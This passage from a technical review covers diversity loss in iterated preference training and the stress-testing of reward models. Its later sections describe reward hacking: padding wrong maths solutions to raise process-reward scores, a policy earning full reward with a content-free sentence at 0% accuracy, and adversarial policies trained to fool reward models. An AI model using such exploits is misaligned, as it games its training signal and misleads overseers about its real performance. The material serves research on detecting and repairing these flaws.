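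## Keeping diversity over repeated rounds of training

When preference training runs in rounds, a small loss of variety can become a large one. If one round's model writes fewer spiritual replies to grieving users, judges see fewer of them in the next round, and the next model has less chance to learn that some people want them.

### How a modest preference compounds

In the earlier case, 60% of annotators prefer a secular reply, the starting model writes both kinds equally often, and β is 1. One round of training brings the secular share to 60%.

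Teams that repeat DPO typically make that policy the reference model for the next round, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes. The second round then multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, but starts from odds of 1.5 instead of 1. After $T$ rounds, the odds between responses $a$ and $b$ are

$$\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_T(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{T/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$.

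| Round | Secular share at the start | Sets of four candidates with no spiritual reply | Secular share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 13% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 23% | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 35% | 84% |

If the team updates the reference model every round, ten rounds at a β of 1 have the same optimum as one round at a β of 0.1, which is 98% secular. A strong drift penalty in each round therefore does little to limit the total drift. If the team instead keeps the starting model as the reference throughout, the optimum stays at 60% secular however many rounds it runs.

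The candidate replies also become less varied. When all four replies in a set are secular, no pair pushes the model away from spiritual replies, which probably slows the drift in practice. But these sets also provide no evidence about what the other 40% of annotators want.

Real runs stop short of the optimum in every round, so these percentages show the direction of the drift better than its speed. Labelling errors can compound in the same way. *TPMM-DPO* points out that if noisy preferences distort one round's policy, the distortion carries over into the next round's objective.

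### Why one of several equally good answers wins

If annotators like two replies equally, the formula leaves their odds unchanged. But training uses a limited number of samples, so chance can favour one reply. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares this to the Pólya urn, a classic problem in probability.

The simplest urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw has a two in three chance of being red. The share of red balls eventually settles, but any final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. There is a 20% chance that one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls, although neither colour had an advantage at the start.

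Training with GRPO has a similar feedback loop when a program marks each response as right or wrong.

1. The model samples $K$ responses to a prompt, and equally good kinds appear in unequal numbers. With two equally common kinds and eight samples, an exact four–four split happens only 27% of the time.

2. Every correct response gets the same reinforcement, so the kind that appeared more often gets more in total.

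3. That kind is then more likely to appear in the next sample. The expected change in the log-odds between two kinds is proportional to the difference in their probabilities, so the gap widens faster as it grows.

4. Once a kind's probability is well below $1/K$, it is usually missing from the sample and loses ground to the kinds that are present. A kind with a probability of 0.5% appears in only 8% of samples of 16.

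Lochab and colleagues tested this in a toy setting with three correct outputs. GRPO started with equal probabilities for all three and collapsed onto an arbitrary one. This is more extreme than the urn, where a fairly even split can last. They call the loss irreversible, though a rare correct response would still be reinforced whenever it appeared.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that GRPO ends up giving a single answer with certainty in a simplified model that has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With the penalty, *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that correct answers gain probability in proportion to their starting probabilities if training has access to all of them, so their relative odds stay the same. But the penalty protects diversity less if the reference model is updated each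 round, because the next round's penalty then preserves any chance imbalance from the round before.

Lochab and colleagues' proposed remedy, UCPO, gives extra weight to less probable correct responses. They trained three models and averaged the results over five maths benchmarks. With 64 attempts per problem, the models trained with UCPO solved 3.5–4.8 percentage points more problems than those trained with GRPO. First-attempt accuracy fell by 2.0 points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the other two.

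Chance probably matters less for open-ended replies. A reward model rarely gives two replies exactly the same score, so training will usually favour the higher-scoring one, even if the difference is meaningless.

### Continuing from the last model or restarting

There is some direct evidence that repeatedly training a model on its own fresh samples reduces diversity. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment with invented people, DPO with fresh samples at each step left less than half the diversity of DPO with fixed samples. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether a trait grows when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs.

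One study used DPO to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later round, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones. When each round continued training the latest model, the trait usually grew, sometimes to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly stayed the same or faded. It grew in only one restarted setup, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second round.

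This is a stress test, since no judge was involved and the newest model's response always won. It also doesn't separate the effect of the policy's starting point from that of the reference model. Each round used its starting model as the reference, so restarting the policy also restored the original reference. The formula above suggests that the reference matters, but the starting point probably does too, because real runs stop before they reach the optimum.

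Roe and colleagues also measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible continuations. At first this spread increased as the trait grew, so the responses became less predictable even as they all moved in the same direction. A team that tracked only this measure would have thought the model was becoming more diverse.

### Keeping old responses and choosing varied ones

DIVE, a method by Qin and colleagues, tries to stop the loss of diversity by changing the training data. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the solutions in GSM8K (7,473 school maths problems) and, separately, in MATH (7,500 harder problems). They then ran up to six rounds of DPO, each time using the previous round's model as the reference. In each round, the latest model wrote 10 or 50 solutions to every training problem, and a program sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. The ordinary method makes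 up to five preference pairs per problem from these solutions, and DIVE adds three steps to it.

1. It pools the new solutions with those from all earlier rounds.

2. It turns the solutions into embeddings and removes extreme outliers with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. Qin and colleagues added this step because choosing for diversity alone seemed to select poor solutions and could reduce accuracy.

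3. It picks one remaining solution at random, then repeatedly adds whichever solution makes the selected group most diverse.

The table gives the mean embedding distance among the trained model's correct solutions, and the shares of test problems it solved on the first attempt and within 50 attempts.

| Method | GSM8K: distance | First attempt | Within 50 | MATH: distance | First attempt | Within 50 |
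|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 samples | 0.111 | 70.4% | 97.6% | 0.247 | 17.6% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary, 50 samples | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| Pooling only, 50 samples | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% | 0.247 | 19.0% | 60.6% |
| Selection only, 50 samples | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% | 0.264 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| DIVE, 50 samples | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

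With the ordinary method, taking 50 samples instead of 10 made the trained model less diverse, possibly because a larger pool yields more preference pairs and the model trains longer. With DIVE, the distance on GSM8K rose from 0.106 to 0.152 at about the same accuracy. Most of the gain came from filtering and selecting the solutions. Pooling helped less, and with 10 samples on MATH, pooling alone slightly reduced diversity.

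These figures come from each method's best round, so a row may compare an early round of one method with a late round of another. This could distort the comparison, because the ordinary method loses variety with every round. But Qin and colleagues also plotted all six rounds, and DIVE was more diverse in every one, and the gap widened over time. DIVE selected solutions using two of the measures in the evaluation, which could have inflated its scores on those two, but it also did better on measures it hadn't used, such as the number of different sequences of equations.

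The extra variety didn't help the model solve more problems. On MATH, the model solved 58.6% of problems within 50 attempts with DIVE and 60.6% with the ordinary method, even though varied solutions should help most on this test. The DIVE experiments are good evidence that data selection can preserve variety over several rounds, but they don't show that this variety is useful.

A further test compared pooling with fresh sampling. One version collected 10 new solutions per problem in each round and kept the old ones, for a total of 60. The other matched the size of that pool with new solutions each round, sampling 10 per problem, then 20, and so on up to 60, for a total of 210. The pooled version stayed more diverse with less than a third of the samples. Solutions from earlier rounds include kinds that the current model rarely writes.

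Pooling is harder to apply to open-ended prompts. A correct solution from the first round is still correct in the sixth, but an early reply to a grieving user may be much worse than the current model's replies. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most, so a team should rescore old replies and use them as chosen responses only if they meet the current standard.

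### Repeating RLHF

In RLHF, a team also has to decide what to do with the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the main options over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels in place of people and graded the results.

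Each round involved collecting preferences on 1,000 prompts and training a new reward model on either the latest comparisons only, all comparisons so far, or a fixed-size sample of all comparisons so far. The policy could restart from the original fine-tuned model, continue from the last policy, or start from a weighted average of the last policy's parameters before and after its round of training.

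Training the reward model on all the comparisons worked best by a wide margin. Restarting from the original model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, in which a policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every design still had some overoptimisation after the fourth.

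Wolf and colleagues measured quality, so their results don't show directly which design keeps the most variety. They warn that if a policy keeps training from the previous round, its entropy may collapse, leaving too little variety for it to improve further. Old data preserves variety in DIVE, and Wolf and colleagues' results give a second reason to keep it, which is that it helps the reward model score responses the current policy no longer writes.

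### EvoPref: evolving a population of models

All these methods pass a single model from round to round. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) instead evolves a population of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a language model behaves while the model's own weights stay fixed. The search starts with 32 random adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct and runs for 50 generations.

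In every generation, each adapter answers 256 prompts. A reward model scores the answers for helpfulness and a safety classifier scores them for harmlessness, while a set of 100 questions tests honesty. NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, favours an adapter if no other is at least as good on all three scores and better on one. Among these, it favours those whose scores are less close to other adapters' scores. The algorithm makes new adapters by adding random noise to the selected ones, and 30% of the time it also averages them with an adapter from an archive. The archive is a 10 × 10 × 10 grid over the three scores and keeps one adapter per cell, so the search can't lose a combination of scores once it has found it.

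The table gives median coverage. ORPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, while MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA are other evolutionary algorithms.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| EvoPref | 82.5% |
| EvoPref without averaging of adapters | 79.0% |
| EvoPref with 8 adapters instead of 32 | 75.1% |
| EvoPref without the archive | 71.2% |
| EvoPref without the preference for uncrowded regions | 70.0% |
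| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% |
| MOEA/D | 76.9% |
| ORPO | 70.0% |
| Random search | 68.8% |
| DPO | 67.1% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that evolutionary search finds much more diverse ways to align a model than ordinary training does. The ablations show that both the archive and the crowding rule matter within EvoPref, but the broader conclusion has several problems.

Coverage here is the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeds 60%. It measures how many topics a method handles well, so a model that always gave the same correct answer to a prompt could score 100%. Random search also scored higher than DPO, which suggests either that the measure has little to do with preference training or that the DPO baseline was weak. EvoPref also did better on Self-BLEU, which compares responses with each other, scoring 0.297 against ORPO's 0.389.

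The archive's axes measure three qualities, helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so two adapters with the same scores compete for one cell even if one writes spiritual replies and the other secular ones. The archive therefore preserves different trade-offs between these qualities, but not different kinds of reply.

EvoPref also produces more than 100 adapters, while DPO and ORPO each produce one model. A large collection is likely to cover more than a single model, whatever the training method. MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA are fairer comparisons because they also maintain populations, and EvoPref leads them by only about 4–6 points.

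The paper's theory doesn't support the result either. It predicts the expected share of modes covered as at least

$$1 - e^{-\mu T/(g^m c)}$$

where μ is the population size (32), $T$ the number of generations (50), $g^m$ the number of cells (1,000), and $c$ the average number of cells per mode (about 4). The exponent is then −0.4 and the result 0.33, but Guo and colleagues report 0.80, close to the coverage they observed. The formula gives 0.80 only if $c$ is left out. The position of $c$ also looks wrong, because a mode that spans four cells should be easier to find than one that spans a single cell.

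### A later version of EvoPref

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), also describes EvoPref, but its baseline results are quite different. A single DPO model has 34.7% coverage in the thesis, compared with 67.1% in the EvoPref paper. These appear to be two different experiments under the same name.

| | Paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
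| Generations | 50 | 200 |
| What the search rewards | Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | Reward, and behavioural distance from other adapters |
| What coverage counts | Clusters of prompts answered accurately | Occupied cells in a 75-cell grid of behaviours |
| Coverage of a single DPO model | 67.1% | 34.7% |
| Coverage of EvoPref | 82.5% | 81.7% |

The two EvoPref figures are close, but they measure different things, so the thesis doesn't replicate the paper. The thesis has the better test of diversity, because its grid describes what the responses are like. It also includes an important control, 28 DPO models trained with different random seeds, to match EvoPref's 28 adapters. Those DPO models covered 54.3% of the grid, so having many models accounts for about 20 of the 47 percentage points separating a single DPO model from EvoPref.

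The remaining advantage is substantial, but the comparison favours EvoPref because its search directly rewards distance between behaviours, apparently in the same space that the grid divides, whereas DPO does not reward this distance. The thesis calls a method with 63.8% coverage the strongest non-evolutionary baseline, although its table lists Group DPO at 68.4%. EvoPref's mean reward was slightly lower than the single DPO model's (0.83 versus 0.88).

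A population could be useful in repeated preference training if different adapters wrote the candidates for each round. Neither set of results tests this. For now, asking one model for several different responses is much simpler and has better evidence.

### Several models trained on each other's outputs

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied language models that train on each other's outputs. They split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After training, each copy wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the copies for the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured perplexity, or how poorly the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

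A single model did best at first because it had all the data. But it deteriorated quickly, and a group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. With a larger model, the best group size over ten rounds was 16. When the team replaced 10% of the generated text with real text in each round, the single model improved most and the differences shrank, but larger groups still gained an advantage as the rounds went on.

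Hodel and West suggest that text from one model can correct another's errors. They also point out that each model in a larger group trains on less text, which helps once the text has become harmful. Their follow-up tests suggest that the amount of text doesn't explain the whole effect.

The study involved no preferences, judges or chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about candidate sets. It suggests that a team could keep several models separate for a few rounds of training and combine their responses. But the models would have to differ in ways that matter to users, and the 21 models behind PRISM mostly did not.

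### What to log in each round

*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes models whose predictions lose entropy, becoming less varied, while their validation results stay stable or even improve. Visible damage comes later, so the fall in entropy can serve as an early warning.

One measure of diversity isn't enough. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations. In texts of equal length, the last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the original, but a measure that gives more weight to common words showed an increase in diversity. The model had lost rare words while relying less on the most common ones.

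The same can happen with kinds of reply. Suppose a model begins with four kinds, in shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, and ends with two kinds at 50% each. Half the kinds have disappeared, yet the effective number of kinds has risen from 1.8 to 2.0.

The following routine would catch most of these problems.

1. Before the first round, set aside about 200 prompts that will never appear in training, and apply the earlier measurement protocol to the starting model. Repeat it with the same settings after every round.

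2. Compare each round's figures with the starting model's as well as the previous round's. A loss of 8% per round may look like noise, but it adds up to 39% after six rounds.

3. Record how many candidate sets contain only one kind of response.

4. Track the share of each kind of response that matters on contested topics, such as spiritual replies to grieving users. This can reveal a growing trait that general measures of variety miss.

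5. Measure the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence from the current reference goes back to zero whenever the reference moves, so it can look small in every round while the total keeps growing.

6. Measure quality with a judge that played no part in training, and have people read some of the responses.

### When to intervene

The urn account suggests intervening when the share of an important kind of response falls to about $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of candidates per prompt, though no study has tested any such threshold. With eight candidates, the threshold is 12.5%, and about two thirds of candidate sets still include that kind of response at that share, compared with only about a fifth at 3%.

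The fix depends on where the variety disappeared. If the candidate responses have become less varied, the team can ask the model for several different responses at once and add good ones from earlier rounds. If pair selection removed the variety, the team should change how it selects pairs. If training removed it, the team can restart from the original model with the pairs from all rounds, use the original model as the reference, or reward variety directly.

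A fall in variety is no reason to act if the acceptable responses are as varied as before.

It also makes sense to stop early. Most of Wolf and colleagues' methods gained little after three rounds, and accuracy in Qin and colleagues' experiments usually peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds. If quality has stopped improving and variety is still falling, the team should go back to an earlier model, so it needs to save the model and all its candidates after every round.

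## Using diverse responses to find errors in a reward model

Suppose a reward model overrates replies to the grieving user that repeat a comforting phrase. A search that only maximises reward may find this error and then keep producing variants of it, since it has no incentive to look for others. MAP-Elites, with an archive sorted by kind of flaw, would keep the worst example of each kind. It might also find replies that invent a line of scripture or hide a dismissive remark in formal language. The hypothesis is that a varied search finds more of a reward model's errors, and that training on the results corrects more of them.

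The most direct test of this idea found a serious error in a reward model. But random search found at least as many kinds of error, and training on the errors it found repaired the model at least as well.

### Reward over-optimisation

Errors in a reward model matter because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. A second reward model, the proxy, learned from the gold model's labels, and a policy then trained against the proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the start but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that distance.

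A simple formula fits the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and falls back to its initial value at about 55.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

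### A stress test of process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. Developers then combine the step scores into a single score, usually by taking their mean or minimum.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, used MAP-Elites to attack such models. They start with a correct solution to a maths problem and edit it so that the final answer is wrong. If $S$ is the model's score for a whole solution, between 0 and 1, the gain from an edit is

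$$\ell = \mathbf{1}\{\text{original correct, edited wrong}\} \times \max\big(0,\; S(\text{edited}) - S(\text{original})\big)$$

The first factor is 1 if a program finds that both conditions hold, and 0 otherwise. An edit with a positive gain is an exploit because it makes the solution worse but raises its score.

The archive has five kinds of edit and five strengths of each, which makes 25 cells. An edit can add a confident but unjustified conclusion, pad the solution with extra "checking" steps, state the wrong result in formal mathematical language, change the final number to a nearby one, or repeat the wrong answer several times. For each problem, the search tried five starting edits and then 40 mutations.

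The main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an openly available process reward model. On 107 school maths problems from GSM8K, the search found 44 exploits when the score was the mean of the step scores and only one when it was the minimum. The 44 exploits came from 17% of the problems and filled ten of the 25 cells. The largest raised the score by 0.294, but many were small, and only 3% of the problems had an exploit that raised it by more than 0.2.

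### Why padding works

Most of the exploits padded the solution. Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar u$. The mean then changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

Adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises the mean by 0.15, from 0.60 to 0.75.

An exploit also has to make the answer wrong, which may lower the score of one step. If all four original steps score 0.6 and the wrong answer cuts one of them to 0.2, their mean falls to 0.5. The four padding steps then raise the mean to 0.7, still above the correct solution's 0.6. The minimum falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and padding cannot raise it. However, rewriting the weakest step can raise the minimum, so minimum scoring blocks only padding.

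A control experiment showed that the padding did not need to be deceptive. Shihab and Afrin replaced the five kinds of edit with mechanical ones, all of which also changed the final number. Under mean scoring, the search found 47 exploits, all from the two edits that added empty filler or restated the goal and none from the three that only damaged the reasoning.

The results varied with the reward model and the problems.

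| Reward model and problems | Exploits, mean scoring | Exploits, minimum scoring | Largest gain, mean scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 44 | 1 | 0.294 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 (harder problems) | 41 | 19 | 0.232 |
| RLHFlow, GSM8K | 645 | 675 | 0.005 |

On the harder problems, minimum scoring left 19 exploits, but the largest gained only 0.020. The RLHFlow model, a process reward model built on Llama-3.1, had exploits in all 25 cells, but none was large enough to matter much. Counting exploits, or the cells that contain them, can therefore make the safer model look worse.

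### What coverage can guarantee

Cell coverage in an audit like this can refer to the cells searched, the cells with exploits, or the cells repaired. A cell is searched if the search scored at least one valid edit in it. It has an exploit if at least one edit raised the score. It is repaired if, after retraining, no edit in it can gain more than a small stated amount, ε. Training on one exploit from a cell may not repair it, because other exploits in the cell may still work. If a fresh attack fails, that is evidence of repair but not proof.

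Let $\rho$ be the fraction of cells repaired, $U$ the largest gain available in the other cells before the repair, and $\zeta$ the most that the repair increased the gain in any of them. Shihab and Afrin prove that, after the repair,

$$\text{average worst gain per cell} \;\le\; \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)(U+\zeta)$$

$$\text{worst gain in any cell} \;\le\; \max(\varepsilon,\; U+\zeta)$$

Suppose a team repairs 24 of 25 cells to within 0.02, the last cell still allows a gain of 0.30, and the repair did no harm elsewhere. The average is at most about 0.031, but the worst case is still 0.30. The fraction $\rho$ appears only in the bound on the average. It can't limit the worst case, because if every cell starts out equally bad, repairing all but one leaves the worst case unchanged.

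An artificial grid of 576 cells illustrates this. The true severity of every cell was known, and the worst was set to 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and every cell it reached counted as repaired, with a remaining severity of about 0.02.

| Evaluations | Cells repaired | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
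| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, the worst remaining error was 0.62. It would have been about 0.06 if it had shrunk in proportion to the number of unrepaired cells. High coverage can therefore leave a severe error, but this example doesn't show how often that happens in real reward models, because the severities were artificial and the repair was perfect by construction.

A guarantee about the worst case needs some information on how similar the untested attacks are to the tested ones. Shihab and Afrin supply this with a distance between attacks. The covering radius, $r$, is the distance from the most isolated possible attack to the nearest one in the audit. If the gain can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, and no audited attack gains more than ε, then

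$$\text{worst gain} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

They tried this on the Qwen archive, estimating $L$ at 0.46, setting ε to 0.02 and treating different kinds of edit as at least 1 apart. Auditing 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells gave the same figure, 0.48. It fell to 0.02 only when they audited all 25 cells, which was the first time the audit included every kind of edit.

Shihab and Afrin stress that these figures are not guarantees. Their estimate of $L$ is the largest ratio they observed, and the true one may be higher. Their distance compares cells, but two edits in the same cell can read very differently. Nobody has found a distance between texts over which a reward model's score is known to change smoothly. The theorem still gives a practical reason to spread tests over different kinds of error instead of testing one kind many times.

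### Random search did as well

With the same budget of 45 evaluations per problem, random search and exhaustive search (which tries every cell in turn) each found exploits in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites and 12% for a search for the single strongest exploit. In a second comparison on half of the problems, exhaustive search again reached 48%, random search and MAP-Elites each reached 40%, and the search for the single strongest exploit reached 18%. Exhaustive search also found slightly larger gains than MAP-Elites.

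A search for one strong error found far fewer kinds of error, so the first half of the hypothesis holds up. But this result only supports trying many kinds of edit, which random search also does.

The repair experiment gave a similar result. Shihab and Afrin trained the reward model on exploits from one half of the problems and attacked it again on the other half, 54 problems in all. Training lowered the exploits' scores below those of the correct solutions and kept scores on clean solutions steady. The ranges in the table come from repeated runs.

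| Source of the exploits used for repair | Problems with an exploit afterwards | Average gain per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8 of 54 | 0.021 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2–4 of 54 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Random search | 2 of 54 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Exhaustive search | 2 of 54 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Strongest exploits only | 2 of 54 | 0.005 |
| Clean solutions only | 8 of 54 | 0.021 |

Training on exploits clearly helped, but the differences between the four sources of exploits were too small to rank them. After the repair with the archive, the largest gain fell from 0.333 to 0.177–0.212, so more than half of the worst-case problem remained. The repaired models were better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but their scores became less accurate as estimates of the probability that a solution was correct.

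An earlier version of the experiment appeared to show a much larger improvement, with exploits falling from 44 to one. But it used different problems before and after the repair, so the paired results are better evidence.

### Whether a 25-cell grid is a fair test

Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that such a small grid can't show whether quality-diversity search is necessary. With 45 evaluations, exhaustive search can try all 25 cells.

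The design also removes the main advantage of MAP-Elites, that a good solution of one kind can lead to a good solution of another. Here a mutation chooses a neighbouring cell and applies that cell's edit to the original solution. The new edit inherits its parent's position in the grid but none of its wording, so the search cannot build on earlier exploits. A fairer test would let a language model rewrite those exploits and would use a grid too large to search in full, such as one with six axes of five levels each (15,625 cells).

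The repair comparison has a different weakness. All 20 exploits found in the repair half were of one kind, padding with checking steps. The reward model in effect had one error to fix, so examples of other errors could not have helped. Shihab and Afrin also tried to test whether repair would carry over to a kind of edit held out of training, but every available exploit was of that kind, so there were none left to train on.

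However, the test does reflect a common situation in practice, where a team can list the errors it is worried about. That team should try them all. The grid is still useful for sorting the results, because someone can read the worst case in each of 25 cells instead of thousands of edits. This benefit comes from the behaviour descriptor rather than from MAP-Elites, since a team can sort the results of a random search in the same way.

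### Errors outside the grid

Minimum scoring looked fairly safe in the stress test, but a policy trained against it learned to exploit it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) attacked the same Qwen reward model, also with minimum scoring. Inserting up to 100 optimised tokens into flawed solutions did not fool it. They then trained a small language model against it on competition problems. Within 100 steps, the policy was answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and receiving the maximum reward of 1.0 with 0% accuracy.

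The sentence contains no mistake for the reward model to penalise. This answer could not have fit in any cell of the 5 × 5 grid. Even if the search had found the exploit, the stress test would have discarded it, as it does any edit without a readable final answer.

With a different reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its average reward on unseen problems was 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

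### Training a model to find errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, deliberately train a policy to find errors in general reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a rough check on quality. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, the attacking policy earns

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

as long as the target scores the response above its average for ordinary responses to that prompt. The attacker is therefore looking for responses that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes. Without the minimum on $R_1$, the attack failed completely.

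Four people compared the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced them. They agreed that the attack had found a real error in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Training a policy against the reward model for too long found a real error in only 18–24% of cases, because many of the policy's responses were still good.

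The attacks exposed a different weakness in each model. The first gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks found on one model mostly did not work on the others, so a list of errors from one reward model is a poor substitute for testing another.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 pairs to its training data, in each of which an ordinary response is preferred to one produced by the attack. They retrain the model from scratch, attack it again and repeat. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. A policy trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model, but its best result was only slightly better. The whole process used about three times as much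 computing time.

Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits because the attacks are too alike, but they did not measure how varied the attacks were. If they are right, an archive that capped the number of examples of each kind might help. They did not try quality-diversity search, but this possible benefit is probably the best reason to keep testing it for this purpose.

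Adv-RM also can't find an error that both reward models share. Disagreement between the models is informative only when it is extreme. Among the attacks, more disagreement correlated strongly with lower quality (−0.70), but among ordinary responses the correlation was close to zero (−0.05).

### Fixing one error can make another worse

Teams often repair reward models one bias at a time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that they still favoured length, flattery and overconfidence, despite years of work on these problems. The reward models also favoured the styles of particular models and were influenced by the order of answers.

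Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and added a penalty for long responses. The responses became shorter but more overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. When the model was trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty had caused these changes.

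Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a repair removed a problem or moved it elsewhere, even if the true rewards are known. The trained policy produces different responses from those in the test set, and the new error may appear only in the policy's responses. They reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved. In the earlier bound, $\zeta$ represents this harm, which is a reason to audit many kinds of error at once.

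Training can reduce several biases in a reward model at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) trained reward models on pooled examples of three biases. The skew towards long responses fell from 60% to 45% (34% for people), towards jargon from 48% to 23% (21% for people), and towards vagueness from 61% to 39%. The average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. As argued above, these results don't show how a policy trained against the repaired models would behave.

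A team can look for a reward model's biases in its scores instead of guessing them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses and identified six likely biases. It then used GPT-4o to add one bias at a time to rejected responses without improving their substance, which produced training data aimed at each bias.

### Varied data and varied preference strengths

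If gaps in the training data cause blind spots, more varied data should prevent some of them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained an initial reward model, used it to estimate how strongly people would prefer one response in each pair, and removed the pairs where the estimated preference was weak. Reward models trained on the remaining data led to better policies for three base models.

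Their explanation is that most datasets have only one label per pair, so if 60% of people prefer one response, the label makes that preference look certain. When they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each, all 12 judgments agreed for over half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest differences, but for fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest.

They also derive a formula in which the error is smallest when preferences are strong and similar in strength. The formula multiplies two averages as if they were independent, although both depend on the difference in reward. Computing the error pair by pair instead gives zero for an exact tie and a maximum when about 78% of people prefer one response. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theory does.

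The result concerns variety in how strongly people prefer one response to another, not variety in the kinds of response. But the filter could still remove evidence about some kinds of response. If people split 60–40 between a secular and a spiritual reply, the difference in reward is only 0.4, so the filter would probably remove the pair. If it removed all such pairs, the reward model would have no direct evidence of how people weigh religious content.

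A team can get both strong preferences and varied kinds of replies by pairing a good spiritual reply with a poor secular one, and a good secular reply with a poor spiritual one. The replies in each pair differ clearly in quality, but whether a reply is spiritual doesn't predict whether it is good.

### How reward models score equally good responses

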